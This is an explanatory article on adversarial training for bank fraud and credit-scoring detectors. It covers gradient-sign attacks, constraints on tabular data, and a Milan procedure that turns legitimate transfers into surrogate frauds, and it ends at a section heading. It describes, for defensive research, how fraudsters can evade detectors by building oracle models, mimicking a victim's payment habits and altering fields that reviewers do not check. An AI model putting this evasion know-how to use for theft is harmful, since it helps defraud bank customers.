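# Adversarial training for transaction data: replacing real records with crafted frauds before training

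## Adversarial training in image classification, and how a fraud detector reads a transaction

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. The developer takes inputs from the training data, alters them so that the model gets them wrong, and trains the model on the altered inputs with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method in the mid-2010s for neural networks that classify images, after they found that changes too small for a person to see could make a network confidently misclassify an image it had classified correctly.

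Banks and card companies use fraud detectors, models that score each payment for how likely it is to be fraudulent. Fraudsters adjust their payments until the score stays low, so several research groups have tried to extend adversarial training from images to tables of transactions. The defender edits real records into artificial frauds, called surrogate frauds, keeps the ones the detector misses, and retrains the detector on them. The method has to be adapted for transactions. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, point out that payment records obey rules that images do not (no transaction has a negative amount) and that detectors mostly work from combinations of a customer's past payments, which a fraudster cannot simply overwrite.

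### The gradient-sign attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misclassifies it. Under the standard definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the altered input must also stay similar to the original by some measure of distance. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the best-known method for making one, which starts from the simplest kind of model.

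A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results to get w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the input, the output changes by w·η. If each feature can change by at most a small amount ε, the attacker has the largest effect by moving every feature by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The output then changes by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is εmn for n features with an average absolute weight of m. For a fixed ε, this total grows with the number of features, so invisible changes to thousands of pixels in an image can add up to a large change in the output.

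For a neural network the same reasoning applies to the loss J, the number that measures how wrong the model is on an input x with label y. Very close to x, a straight line approximates the loss:

J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η·∇x J

Here ∇x J, the gradient, is a list of slopes, one for each feature. Each feature contributes its own change times its own slope, independently of the rest, so the largest total comes from giving every feature a change of size ε with the same sign as its slope:

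x' = x + ε·sign(∇x J)

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Computing the gradient takes one run of backpropagation, the same procedure used in ordinary training, whereas the earlier method solved a separate optimisation problem for every image. This reduction in computation made it practical to produce thousands of adversarial examples.

A toy fraud detector has two standardised features (rescaled so that the average is 0 and one unit is one standard deviation), weights of 2 and −1, and no constant term. For a fraud at (0.3, 0.1), the weighted sum, or logit, is 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. The logistic function turns this into a score of 0.62, so a bank that flags everything above 0.5 catches the fraud. Because the correct label is fraud, the loss rises as the logit falls, and its gradient with respect to the features is (0.62 − 1) × (2, −1), or about (−0.76, 0.38). The attack uses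 only the signs of the gradient. With ε = 0.2, it lowers the first feature by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, which moves the input to (0.1, 0.3). The logit is now 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the score is 0.48, so the bank no longer flags the fraud.

The logit fell by 0.6, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or 0.2 × (2 + 1). No other change within the same limit could have lowered it further. The loss rose from 0.474 to 0.744, slightly above the 0.701 that the linear approximation gives, because the true loss curves upward. The direction of the change is still right, and in this sense the method is exact for logistic regression and only approximate for deeper models.

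Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that adversarial examples arise because deep networks behave almost linearly. If so, an image and its gradient-sign counterpart should lie on the same linear piece of the network's function. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they did not, and that the function was more non-linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one. FGSM still fools networks, so it is safer to treat its derivation as a method for generating adversarial examples than as an explanation of why they exist.

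### Training on the altered inputs

To train on such examples, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with a mixture:

α·J(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·J(θ, x', y)

The first term is the loss on the clean input, and the second is the loss on its altered version with the same label. θ stands for the model's parameters. They set α to 0.5 and did not look for a better value. For the toy fraud, the mixture is half of 0.474 plus half of 0.744, or 0.609. Training adjusts the weights to lower that sum over all records.

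Each altered input exploits one particular set of weights, so the developer has to make new altered inputs as the weights change. Suppose retraining moves the toy detector's weights from (2, −1) to (1, 2). The detector now flags the old adversarial example at (0.1, 0.3) with a logit of 0.7 and a score of 0.67, while the original fraud's logit is still 0.5. But the detector is no safer, because the second weight is now positive and the attacker can lower the second feature as well, reaching (0.1, −0.1) and a logit of −0.1 again. A model trained only on the old examples would seem fixed but remain open to an attack of the same size. The formula doesn't account for the attacker's response either. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so each weight update treats the altered input as fixed.

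For logistic regression, the effect of adversarial training has an exact formula. Training subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the margin by which the model gets each record right, then minimizes the loss on the reduced margin. This penalty fades once the margins are large enough, but if the model already fits its data poorly, the penalty never fades and adversarial training makes the fit worse.

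The first results came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that was already an easy test in 2014. Adversarial training cut a network's error rate on gradient-sign examples (ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1) from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial examples, since random changes mostly cancel out in the weighted sum. The adversarially trained network had an average confidence of 81.4% on the examples it misclassified. Its error on clean digits fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, but later work on harder images did not repeat this improvement.

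Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restated the aim as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S, the perturbation budget, is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training against it. FGSM approximates the inner maximum in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller gradient-sign steps and, whenever one of them leaves the budget, moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. When the budget was large, networks trained on FGSM examples fitted the narrow set of inputs that FGSM produces and had no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD worked better but lowered accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a network that classified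 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training managed 87.3% after PGD training, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Small networks trained this way sometimes assigned every image to one class.

Those figures are dated, but two limits behind them still apply. On MNIST, protection dropped sharply once the attacker slightly exceeded the budget used in training. Lunghi and colleagues, reviewing later work, conclude that training against one type of change typically gives no guarantee against another, and that a defender who trains against a threat that never occurs may lose accuracy without any benefit.

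### Raw features and derived features

An image classifier receives the pixels directly, and the attacker can alter each one. A fraud detector is one step removed from the transaction the bank receives, which has a handful of fields, called raw features. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) uses transfers obtained from an Italian bank. Their raw features are the amount, the time, the customer, the beneficiary's account number (IBAN) and its country, the IP address, the network operator and country of the connection, the online session, and whether the customer had to confirm by text message.

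The bank then computes derived features, which Paladini and colleagues call aggregated, from these fields and the customer's history. For most of theirs, they group the customer's past payments by some field and take the count, sum, average or standard deviation over a window of one hour to thirty days. For example, iban_count_1d is the number of payments to the same account in the last 24 hours. Other features record the hours since the last payment from the same internet address, or whether the customer has paid this beneficiary before (is_new_iban). The team, at the Politecnico di Milano, began with 174 features, including some copied or converted directly from the raw fields. Each of its six detectors ended up using between 30 and 34 of them.

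These features make fraud visible. A transfer of 3,000 euros is unremarkable in itself, but it stands out when it is the first payment to an unknown account from a customer whose transfers average 200 euros. The features also limit the attacker, because a fraudster who has taken over an account can choose the amount, timing and number of payments but cannot set iban_count_1d directly.

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai) gives an example of what goes wrong when someone edits a derived feature directly. Raising a card's count of transactions in the past 24 hours from 5 to 12 implies that seven other transactions took place at different times from the ones on record. Changing those times also changes every other feature that depends on them. Some edits correspond to no possible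 transaction history, which is the main difficulty with gradient steps on tables. It is easier to edit the payment itself and recalculate the features derived from it. If a card has spent 1,200 in the last hour, including 100 in the current payment, and the fraudster cuts that payment to 50, the new sum is 1,150. The Milan group's replacement procedure also works this way.

The raw fields reveal more about some kinds of fraud than others. A thief who logs in with stolen credentials uses his own device, so the connection looks unfamiliar. Malware that hijacks a payment on the victim's computer leaves the connection unchanged. A customer whom a fraudster has talked into paying presumably leaves even fewer traces in these fields. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Union's banking regulator and central bank, attributes 71% of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024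 to manipulation of the payer. A surrogate fraud with a strange internet address represents the first kind of fraud, and training on it teaches the detector little about the other two.

### Rare frauds, alerts and retraining

Fraud is rare. The EBA and ECB count 17.06 million fraudulent payments among the 111.05 billion made in 2024 with cards issued in the European Economic Area, which is 0.015%, or one in about 6,500. The share for credit transfers is 0.002%. A model that called every payment legitimate would be almost perfectly accurate but catch no fraud, so researchers instead measure the share of frauds that a detector catches and the share of legitimate payments that it flags, called the false positive rate.

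The bank sets the balance between missed frauds and false positives by choosing the score at which an alert goes out. Every alert starts an investigation, so the system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) raises only a small fixed number each day. The bank also has to consider its customers. According to *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020), a detector with too many false positives cannot screen payments in real time without seriously harming the people trying to pay.

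The Milan detectors were tested on data containing about 1% frauds, most of them synthetic. The detector built on XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, caught 93.6% of the frauds and flagged 5.0% of the legitimate transfers, so only about one alert in five was a real fraud. This was partly because Paladini and colleagues selected their models with a measure that weights one missed fraud as heavily as roughly a hundred false alarms. At the European fraud rate for credit transfers, the same detector would face 20 frauds in a million payments, catch 19 of them, and raise about 50,000 false alarms. The comparison is rough, because the Italian transfers date from 2012 to 2015 and came through one bank's online service. Still, if adversarial training raised the false positive rate by one percentage point, a bank would get about 10,000 more alerts per million payments.

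A fraud detector also loses accuracy if nobody updates it, because customers change their habits and fraudsters change their methods. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes daily updates as usual. The Milan simulation retrains every one or two weeks and gives older transactions less weight, so that one from six months ago counts about 37% as much as one from today. The labels for retraining come partly from investigators, who can check only what the detector has flagged. If no one reports a missed fraud, it is labelled as a legitimate payment in the next round of training.

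### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack submits an input built so that a trained model misclassifies it, as with the toy fraud at (0.1, 0.3). A poisoning attack puts misleading records into the data on which the model will train. NIST places evasion at deployment and poisoning at training, but when a detector retrains on its own decisions, a successful evasion can also poison it. In the attack that Paladini and colleagues simulate, the bank itself labels a fraud that evades the detector as legitimate, and the mislabeled record enters the training data. The attacker then exploits the weakened model to steal larger sums in the next round.

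Whether this is a practical danger is disputed. Lunghi and colleagues doubt it, because banks process so many transactions that even a large group of fraudsters would struggle to inject enough to change the model. That is a strong objection if the attacker wants to degrade the detector for everyone, but the Milan attacker only wants to keep stealing from thirty particular customers, and the derived features help him. Once the bank has accepted one payment to his account, that account is no longer new to the victim, and the stolen amount raises the victim's average. Later thefts then look less unusual, even if the model's weights hardly change.

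How well an attacker can do any of this depends on what he knows. Researchers speak of white-box attacks, where he knows everything about the detector, black-box attacks, where he knows nothing of its inner workings, and grey-box attacks in between. Paladini and colleagues spell the levels out item by item:

| What the attacker knows | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features the detector uses | no | yes | yes |
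| Learning algorithm | no | no | yes |
| Parameters and settings | no | no | yes |
| Training data | no | no | yes |
| Victims' past transactions | in part | in part | yes |
| Retraining schedule | no | yes | yes |

They regard the white-box case as hardly achievable against a real bank and include it to show the worst possible loss. Melo and colleagues define the black-box setting differently. Their black-box attacker can see the system's decisions, and they also study one who sees its scores, which is much more than the Milan attacker gets in the black-box setting. A robustness figure for "black-box attacks" therefore means little without the test's definition of the term.

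A fraudster's lack of knowledge about the bank's detector gives the bank only limited protection. Probing the live detector is risky, since he can lose a stolen card or an account each time it flags an attempt. But he can build an oracle, a model of his own that imitates the bank's, and test his frauds on that first. This works because adversarial examples transfer between models. In the 2014 experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, examples made to fool the adversarially trained network also fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, and examples made on the ordinary network fooled the trained one 19.6% of the time. To train an oracle, the fraudster needs a set of bank transfers, which is hard to get. He also needs enough of the victim's payment history to compute the derived features, and banking malware can supply that history.

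## Gradient-sign attacks and training applied directly to financial tables

The simplest way to apply adversarial training to fraud detection is to use the method unchanged, treating each column of the table like a pixel and training the detector on the resulting gradient-sign examples. Developers still do this. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a detector that changes a share of its input features by signed gradient steps during training. But such steps often produce records that no bank could receive.

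### One payment after one gradient step

Take an invented card payment of €90, the fifth on its card in 24 hours. The detector reads the amount, three derived features, the age of the card, and the card network. It stores the network in one-hot form, with a column for each network that holds 1 for the right one and 0 for the others. Suppose that lower spending and an older card would lower the fraud score. With ε = 0.1, each numerical field moves by a tenth of its standard deviation, and each network column moves by 0.1:

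| Field | Before | After | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €90 | €80 | none |
| Payments in 24 hours | 5 | 4.6 | a count must be whole |
| Sum over 24 hours | €400 | €350 | fell by €50 when the payment fell by €10 |
| Average over 24 hours | €80 | €74 | €350 divided by 4.6 is about €76 |
| Age of card | 730 days | 790 days | only the bank can write this field |
| Visa / Mastercard | 1 / 0 | 0.9 / 0.1 | no such card exists |

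A fraudster could make only the first of these changes. If he paid €80 instead of €90, the count would stay at 5, the sum would be €390 and the average €78.

Rounding the invalid values undoes part of the attack. The count returns to 5 and the card to Visa, although the lower fraud score depended partly on changing both. Turning the Visa into a Mastercard would take a step larger than 0.5, which would also move the amount by €50 and the card's age by 300 days. Numbering the categories is no better. If groceries are 1, travel 2 and jewellery 3, a step up from groceries leads towards travel only because someone listed them in that order.

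The developer also can't judge by eye whether a change to the payment is small. In an image, ε is small enough if people see no difference. Most investigators would miss a €10 difference in the payment, but one who compared the card's age with the bank's files would immediately notice the extra 60 days.

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how often gradient attacks produce usable records. They ran an adaptive version of PGD, with ε = 0.1 and ten steps, against a small neural network. Then they checked each altered record against its dataset's domain constraints, the rules that a valid record must satisfy. Their measure of detection, PR-AUC, is 1 if the model ranks every fraud above every legitimate payment, and roughly the share of frauds in the data if it ranks at random. These are averages over three runs:

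| Dataset | PR-AUC, clean | PR-AUC, attacked | Valid records that changed the model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS (online card payments) | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Sparkov (simulated card payments) | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Lending Club (loans) | 0.308 | 0.105 | 3.7 |

A fraudster could have submitted almost none of the records the attack produced, even though it sharply lowered PR-AUC. Many altered payments had a card that was partly Visa and partly Mastercard. In the loan data, the gradient steps changed the amount, interest rate, term and monthly instalment separately, although the first three determine the fourth.

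This does not make the models safe, because an attacker can follow the rules from the start. When Zeng and colleagues recalculated the instalment after every step and limited the attack to fields a borrower could influence, the number of valid loan records that fooled the model rose from 3.7 to 2,832. A similar procedure produced only 4.3 such records for the online payments, because the network relied mostly on fields outside a fraudster's control.

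Tree models such as XGBoost have no useful gradient. A tree might give one score to payments above €85 and another to the rest. At €90 the slope of the score is zero, so the gradient-sign formula leaves the payment unchanged, even though lowering the amount to €80 would change the score. Zeng and colleagues therefore discard gradient results for XGBoost and attack it with a method that uses only the model's scores. On the online payments, this attack reduced XGBoost's PR-AUC to 0.037, about what random ranking would give, although only 3% of the altered records were valid.

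### Repairs to the attacks

Several of these problems already had partial solutions by 2021. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony, 2021) adapted three attacks from image research: Boundary, HopSkipJump and ZOO. All three work by querying the model, so they can be used on tree-based models. The main test used German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applications, and treated the 300 risky ones as frauds. An XGBoost model correctly flagged 82 of these in the test data, and the attacks tried to get those 82 accepted.

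The unmodified attacks failed on all 82 applications. They are designed for models with a decision threshold of 0.5, and they stop once the score falls below that. Fraud detectors usually raise alerts at much lower scores, because frauds are rare and the model scores nearly everything low. The Sony model's threshold was 0.192, so an attack that stopped at 0.4 would leave the application flagged. After the team set the attacks to use the real threshold, every application escaped detection.

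ZOO also needed a new loss. It searches for an altered record x' that minimises

‖x' − x‖² + r·f(x')

The first part keeps x' close to the original record x, and f, weighted by r, measures how far the attack is from success. If p is the fraud score, the standard version is f = max(log p − log(1 − p), 0), which is zero whenever p is 0.5 or lower. At a score of 0.3, it therefore no longer drives the search to lower p. Cartella and colleagues replaced it with f = max(p − τ, 0), where τ is the detector's threshold. At a score of 0.3 the new loss is 0.108, so the search continues until the application passes.

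Many of the altered records were still impossible after the threshold was corrected. Of the values that HopSkipJump produced, 87% were unrealistic, compared with 48% for Boundary and 2% for ZOO. After every change, the team rounded values in whole-number fields, raised negative amounts to zero, and gave each one-hot group a single 1. It also reset fields that an applicant cannot edit, such as age and credit history, to their original values whenever an attack changed them. All three attacks still succeeded every time with these corrections in place.

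The last repair replaced the ordinary measure of distance, which treats all fields alike, with one that reflects what a human reviewer would look at. Each field's change is multiplied by a weight:

α·h + β·[(1 − h)(1 − v) + h·v]

Here h is 1 if reviewers check the field and 0 if they don't, v is the field's importance to the model, and α and β set the balance. With α and β both at 0.5, changing a field of importance 0.8 adds 0.9 per unit to the distance if reviewers check it and 0.1 if they don't. This steers the attack toward fields that matter to the model and that reviewers don't check. Cartella and colleagues assumed that reviewers check ten of the twenty fields. Under the new distance, Boundary's changes to those ten fields fell from 592 to 214 across all the applications. The reductions for HopSkipJump (554 to 465) and ZOO (159 to 133) were much smaller.

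The team then used its own model to build modified frauds and submitted 44 of them to a fraud detector in commercial use. The detector gave 35 of them a lower score than the original fraud and accepted six automatically. The team could not describe the system for confidentiality reasons, so it is unclear how typical the result is, but evidence from a working detector is rare.

These repairs handle fields one at a time, so they would turn 4.6 payments into 5 but wouldn't make the sum, count and average agree. Locking the derived features doesn't solve this either. In the invented payment, a locked 24-hour sum would stay at €400 after the fraudster cut the amount to €80, when it should fall to €390. The Sony team didn't test a defence, but its repairs matter for adversarial training, because a detector trained on impossible records learns to resist attacks that nobody can carry out.

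### Foe for Fraud and the anonymised card data

In *Foe for Fraud* (August 2025), Fok, Zeng and colleagues returned to the plain gradient-sign attack (FGSM). They trained a logistic regression and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on a popular public dataset of 284,807 European card transactions from two days in 2013, of which 492 were frauds. They then applied FGSM with ε = 2.2 to the test frauds that the logistic regression had caught, using full access to that model.

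The share of frauds caught fell from 92% to 56%. Accuracy stayed at 99% because so few transactions are frauds. The logistic regression was already a weak detector, since about five in six of its alerts were false. Of the 36 altered frauds that evaded it, 34 also evaded the random forest, which has no gradient and which the attack had never queried.

The 94% transfer rate supports the earlier point that an attacker can use an oracle, but it counts only frauds that had already evaded one model, and Fok and colleagues report no comparison with random changes of the same size. A step of 2.2 is large for this data. In their one worked example, it moves the feature V28 from −0.15 to −2.35. Changes that large in 28 features at once, in any direction, might make the forest misclassify a fraud.

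Fok and colleagues also found that detection stayed at 56% however far they raised ε above 2.2. They suggest that very large changes make a record unrealistic or no longer affect its classification. But on a logistic regression, every increase in ε lowers the logit of every attacked fraud, so a large enough step should make the model miss them all. Rounding is one possible cause of the plateau. The gradient for a fraud is proportional to the score minus 1, so if the computer rounds a very high score to exactly 1, the gradient is zero and the attack doesn't change the record.

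The larger difficulty is that a fraudster can't directly set most of the features. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers released only the time and the amount in their original form. The other 28 features, V1 to V28, are principal components, each a weighted sum of original fields that remain secret. A fraudster would have to find a payment whose real fields, combined with the customer's history, produced all 28 target values at once, and there may be no such payment. In the worked example, the time moved from 48,884 to 48,886.2 seconds and the amount from 19.73 to 17.53. FGSM changes every feature by the same magnitude, here 2.2, which is tiny on a scale of tens of thousands of seconds and huge on V28's scale. The small changes in time and amount are therefore weak evidence for Fok and colleagues' interpretation that the attack works through abstract features, not transaction details.

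The experiment therefore shows that two models trained on the same components share weaknesses, but it doesn't show that anyone could get a fraudulent payment past either of them. Zeng and colleagues, one of whom also worked on *Foe for Fraud*, later used this dataset as a control because its features are anonymised, which leaves no meaningful rules for a record to break. At their much smaller ε of 0.1, on standardised features, the attack changed none of the neural network's classifications on this dataset. This is only weak evidence of safety because each test set contained only about ten frauds.

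### How much gradient-based training recovers

*Foe for Fraud* called for defences but tested none. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, trained a neural network with two hidden layers against the attack. Its abstract mentions both credit scoring and fraud detection, but the experiment uses one unnamed dataset of credit defaults, and the paper only outlines how to extend the work to fraud. The attacks are FGSM and a ten-step PGD with ε = 0.05 on standardised features. They keep each field within its valid range but don't check whether the fields are consistent with one another.

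The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good borrower. Guessing gives 0.5. Adversarial training with PGD had little effect on it:

| | AUROC, clean | AUROC under PGD | Loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.735 | 0.658 | 0.077 |
| Adversarial training | 0.743 | 0.666 | 0.077 |

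On this measure, the trained model regained about a tenth of the performance lost to the attack, though Baviskar calls the recovery substantial in the abstract. The gain may not reflect resistance to the attack, because the model improved by the same 0.008 on clean data and lost just as much to the attack as before. Training more clearly improved calibration, the match between predicted and actual default rates. Under attack, the average gap between the two fell from about 8 percentage points to 3. Baviskar also reports that the attack raised the loan portfolio's expected loss by 5%, but this figure comes from the model's predictions and doesn't measure money a lender would lose. The attack lowers defaulters' risk scores but also raises those of good borrowers, who have no reason to make themselves look riskier.

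*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Twente, reports much larger gains. The team used about 396,000 Lending Club loans and let its attacks alter only what an applicant could plausibly influence, such as income, debt-to-income ratio, credit balance and the purpose of the loan. Because the debt-to-income ratio depends on income, changing the two separately can still produce a contradictory application.

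The team trained three kinds of model, each time on 80% clean and 20% altered records, and tested every version against several attacks. Besides FGSM and PGD, these included DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that reverses a decision, and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets some fields to their lowest or highest value without using the gradient. The AUROC figures for the transformer, a type of neural network, are typical:

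| Training data | Clean test | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM examples | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With a mixture of attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on FGSM examples helped greatly against FGSM and moderately against DeepFool, but not against salt-and-pepper noise. PGD results were almost identical to those for FGSM. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that a defence built on a single attack makes a model look more resilient than it is, and they recommend training on a mixture of attacks.

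The score of 0.980 is suspicious, however, because it is higher than the same model's score on clean loans. The retrained transformer caught 94% of the defaults that the attack had altered but only 68% of the unaltered ones, so the attack made defaults easier to detect. Niewzwaag and colleagues partly explain this by noting that the attack moves fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The shift alone may also have been enough to identify a default, because the results suggest that the attack altered only defaults. Each model recognised exactly the same share of good loans with and without the attack.

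*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had reported a similar effect in image classifiers ten years earlier and named it label leaking. The gradient-sign step depends on the correct label, so a network trained on such steps can learn to infer the label from the step. One network classified 77% of clean images correctly and 86% to 89% of attacked ones. The paper proposes calculating the step from the label the model predicts instead of the true one.

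The Twente results for logistic regression give a further reason for doubt. After FGSM training, the model's AUROC was 0.898 on clean loans and 0.947 on attacked ones. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, so steps calculated from the retrained weights could only have made defaults look safer and lowered the AUROC. The higher figure suggests that the altered records were made for a different model, probably the original one. A fraudster who adapted to the retrained model would be a harder test.

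Niewzwaag and colleagues report little loss on clean data, but the training also made the model miss more defaults. The FGSM-trained transformer's accuracy on clean loans rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, while the share of defaults it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. It approved more loans, which raised its accuracy because most loans are good. A lender could catch some of the missed defaults by lowering the threshold for rejecting a loan, but would also reject more good borrowers.

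Zeng and colleagues provide better evidence for adversarial training. They tested it against attacks that followed the implemented rules and altered only fields the attacker could change. They trained their neural network on examples from the same adaptive version of PGD, at the same ε. Its PR-AUC under attack rose from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on the online payments, and from 0.501 to 0.577 on the simulated payments. On the anonymised card data it fell slightly, from 0.598 to 0.580, well within the variation between runs. The comparison doesn't include the adversarially trained networks' scores on unaltered data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from resistance to attack and how much from a better fit to the data.

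In these studies, the direct method protected neural networks, to varying degrees, against small gradient-based changes like those used in training. It gave little protection against other kinds of change, such as salt-and-pepper noise, and the Milan group found that it failed against frauds that mimic a customer's usual payments. None of the studies trained a tree model this way. They also limited the attacker's changes by standard deviations or shares of a field's range, whereas a fraudster is limited by the amount of money he wants to take and the fields he can control.

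## How the Politecnico di Milano method replaces real transfers with surrogate frauds

Most of the attacks in the previous section disguise a fraud or a risky loan application, but Paladini and colleagues start from a legitimate transfer and edit it so that it describes a theft. They assume a thief who studies his victim's payments and imitates them, rather than one who adds small amounts of noise to a record. His transfers therefore resemble the customer's ordinary ones, and a search of the training data for unusual records is unlikely to find them.

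### The procedure

Most published attacks assume a detector that never changes, as Lunghi and colleagues point out. The Milan bank retrains its detector regularly and runs the whole procedure at each update:

1. Train the detector with its usual algorithm, features and settings. The training data include any surrogate frauds from earlier updates.
2. Pick random legitimate transfers from those that have arrived since the last update. Skip customers with too little history, for example fewer than three transfers.
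3. Edit the raw fields of each transfer so that it describes a theft.
4. Recompute the derived features from the edited transfer and the customer's payment history.
5. Run the detector from step 1 on the edited transfers. Keep those it accepts as legitimate and discard those it flags.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are N surrogate frauds, or until the search reaches a set number of rounds.
7. Put each surrogate fraud into the training data in place of its original, with the label "fraud".
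8. Train the detector again on the new data, and use this version until the next update.

In symbols, let x be a legitimate transfer, H the customer's history, T the random edit and φ the calculation of the features. The detector f gives 0 for "legitimate" and 1 for "fraud". The bank keeps T(x) only if

f(φ(T(x), H)) = 0

and then replaces the training example (φ(x, H), 0) with (φ(T(x), H), 1).

In step 5, the bank tests its frauds as the thief does, but on the real detector instead of his oracle. When the oracle flags a planned theft, the simulated thief lowers the amount and tries again until the oracle accepts it or the sum is no longer worth stealing. When the detector flags an edited transfer, the bank discards it and picks another. The bank's surrogates therefore contain only sums that customers really paid, not sums lowered to get past the detector.

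The search takes longer as the detector improves. To get 1,000 surrogates, the bank has to edit about 2,000 transfers if the detector misses half of them, and about 20,000 if it misses one in twenty. Paladini and colleagues report that valid candidates became harder to find over time, which is why step 6 has a limit.

PGD training makes new examples throughout training to keep up with the model's changing weights. The Milan procedure makes its surrogates once per update, against the detector from step 1, and doesn't check the final detector from step 8 for new weaknesses. Those aren't addressed until the next update, which starts by training on all the surrogates so far, so new surrogates have to evade a detector that has already learned from the old ones.

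The bank trains its detector twice at each update, which takes little computation with models this small. The XGBoost detector has 32 trees, each at most two levels deep. Recomputing derived features is more demanding on large datasets. Melo and colleagues started from about 180 million card payments and trained separate models to estimate these features.

### Which fields change

To imitate a first theft from a customer, the bank gives new random values to six raw fields: the beneficiary's account number, that account's country, the IP address, the network operator (stored together with its country), the online session, and whether the transfer needed confirmation by text message. It draws the account's country and the operator according to how often each occurs in the real data. It leaves the customer, amount and time unchanged.

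The repaired attacks in the previous section changed only what a fraudster could control. The Milan method leaves the amount and time unchanged, even though the thief controls these most directly, because he will use that control to copy his victim. If she usually sends about €3,000 on a Friday evening, he can do the same. The simulated thief calculates the mean and standard deviation of her past amounts and avoids placing several thefts in the same day or hour. He can't send the money to her usual supplier, because the supplier would receive it. And if he has only her password and codes, he has to log in from his own connection.

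A real transfer already has an amount and a time that fit the customer's habits. By keeping both in the surrogate fraud, the bank imitates those habits well without having to guess what amount and time a thief would choose.

Some of the six fields limit a thief more than others, although Paladini and colleagues treat the differences in all of them as impossible to overcome. The thief always needs an account he controls, but it could be Italian, and he could connect through the victim's own network operator. The surrogates cover some of these cases, because random draws from the real data will sometimes return the customer's usual country or operator.

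The team models only theft with stolen credentials, which it describes as a simplification. To cover payments that malware redirects, the bank would need surrogates with a new beneficiary and an unchanged connection. Extending the procedure to these should be fairly easy, because the team already includes synthetic frauds of this kind in its ordinary training data.

### A transfer of €3,100

Paladini and colleagues illustrate the edit with a transfer from October 2014. Codes replace the customer's identity, account numbers and internet addresses to protect privacy.

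| Raw field | Original | Surrogate fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | ebbd51e… | ebbd51e… |
| Amount | €3,100 | €3,100 |
| Time | 24 October 2014, 18:03:31 | 24 October 2014, 18:03:31 |
| Beneficiary's account | fcee514… | 48c8c58… |
| Country of the account | Italy | Spain |
| Network operator | AS3269, Italy | AS12874, Italy |
| Internet address | cdb452a… | eda9d1d… |
| Online session | 2d90d9a… | 1e1b0d0… |
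| Confirmation by text message | yes | no |
| Label | legitimate | fraud |

The surrogate sends the same sum at the same second, but to a Spanish account and through a different Italian network operator.

The example doesn't include the derived features, so the following history is invented. Suppose the customer made three other transfers in the previous 30 days, all at about six in the evening and from her home connection. She paid her supplier €2,900 on 3 October and €3,100 on 13 October, and a garage €600 on 21 October. The supplier and the garage both have Italian accounts. The original transfer of 24 October is another payment to the supplier. She has never paid anyone in Spain or used the other network operator.

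Counting only earlier payments, the derived features change like this:

| Derived feature (invented history) | Original | Surrogate fraud |
|---|---|---|
| First payment to this account | no | yes |
| Payments to this account, 30 days | 2 | 0 |
| Sum paid to this account, 30 days | €6,000 | €0 |
| Amount compared with the average to this account, 30 days | €100 more | nothing to compare |
| Hours since last payment to this country | 72 | none before |
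| Hours since last payment from this internet address | 72 | none before |
| Hours since last payment through this operator | 72 | none before |
| Average payment from this internet address, 30 days | €2,200 | none before |
| All payments, 7 days | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of all payments, 14 days | €3,700 | €3,700 |

Every feature that depends on the beneficiary or the connection has changed, and the new values are consistent with one another. The last two rows depend on neither, so they are unchanged. A detector that used only the amount and timing of her spending would find nothing unusual.

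This surrogate may never reach the training data. A detector that already treats first payments to foreign accounts as suspicious would flag it, and the bank would discard it. The surrogates that remain are probably less obvious on average, with an Italian account or a smaller sum.

### Repeat thefts from the same customer

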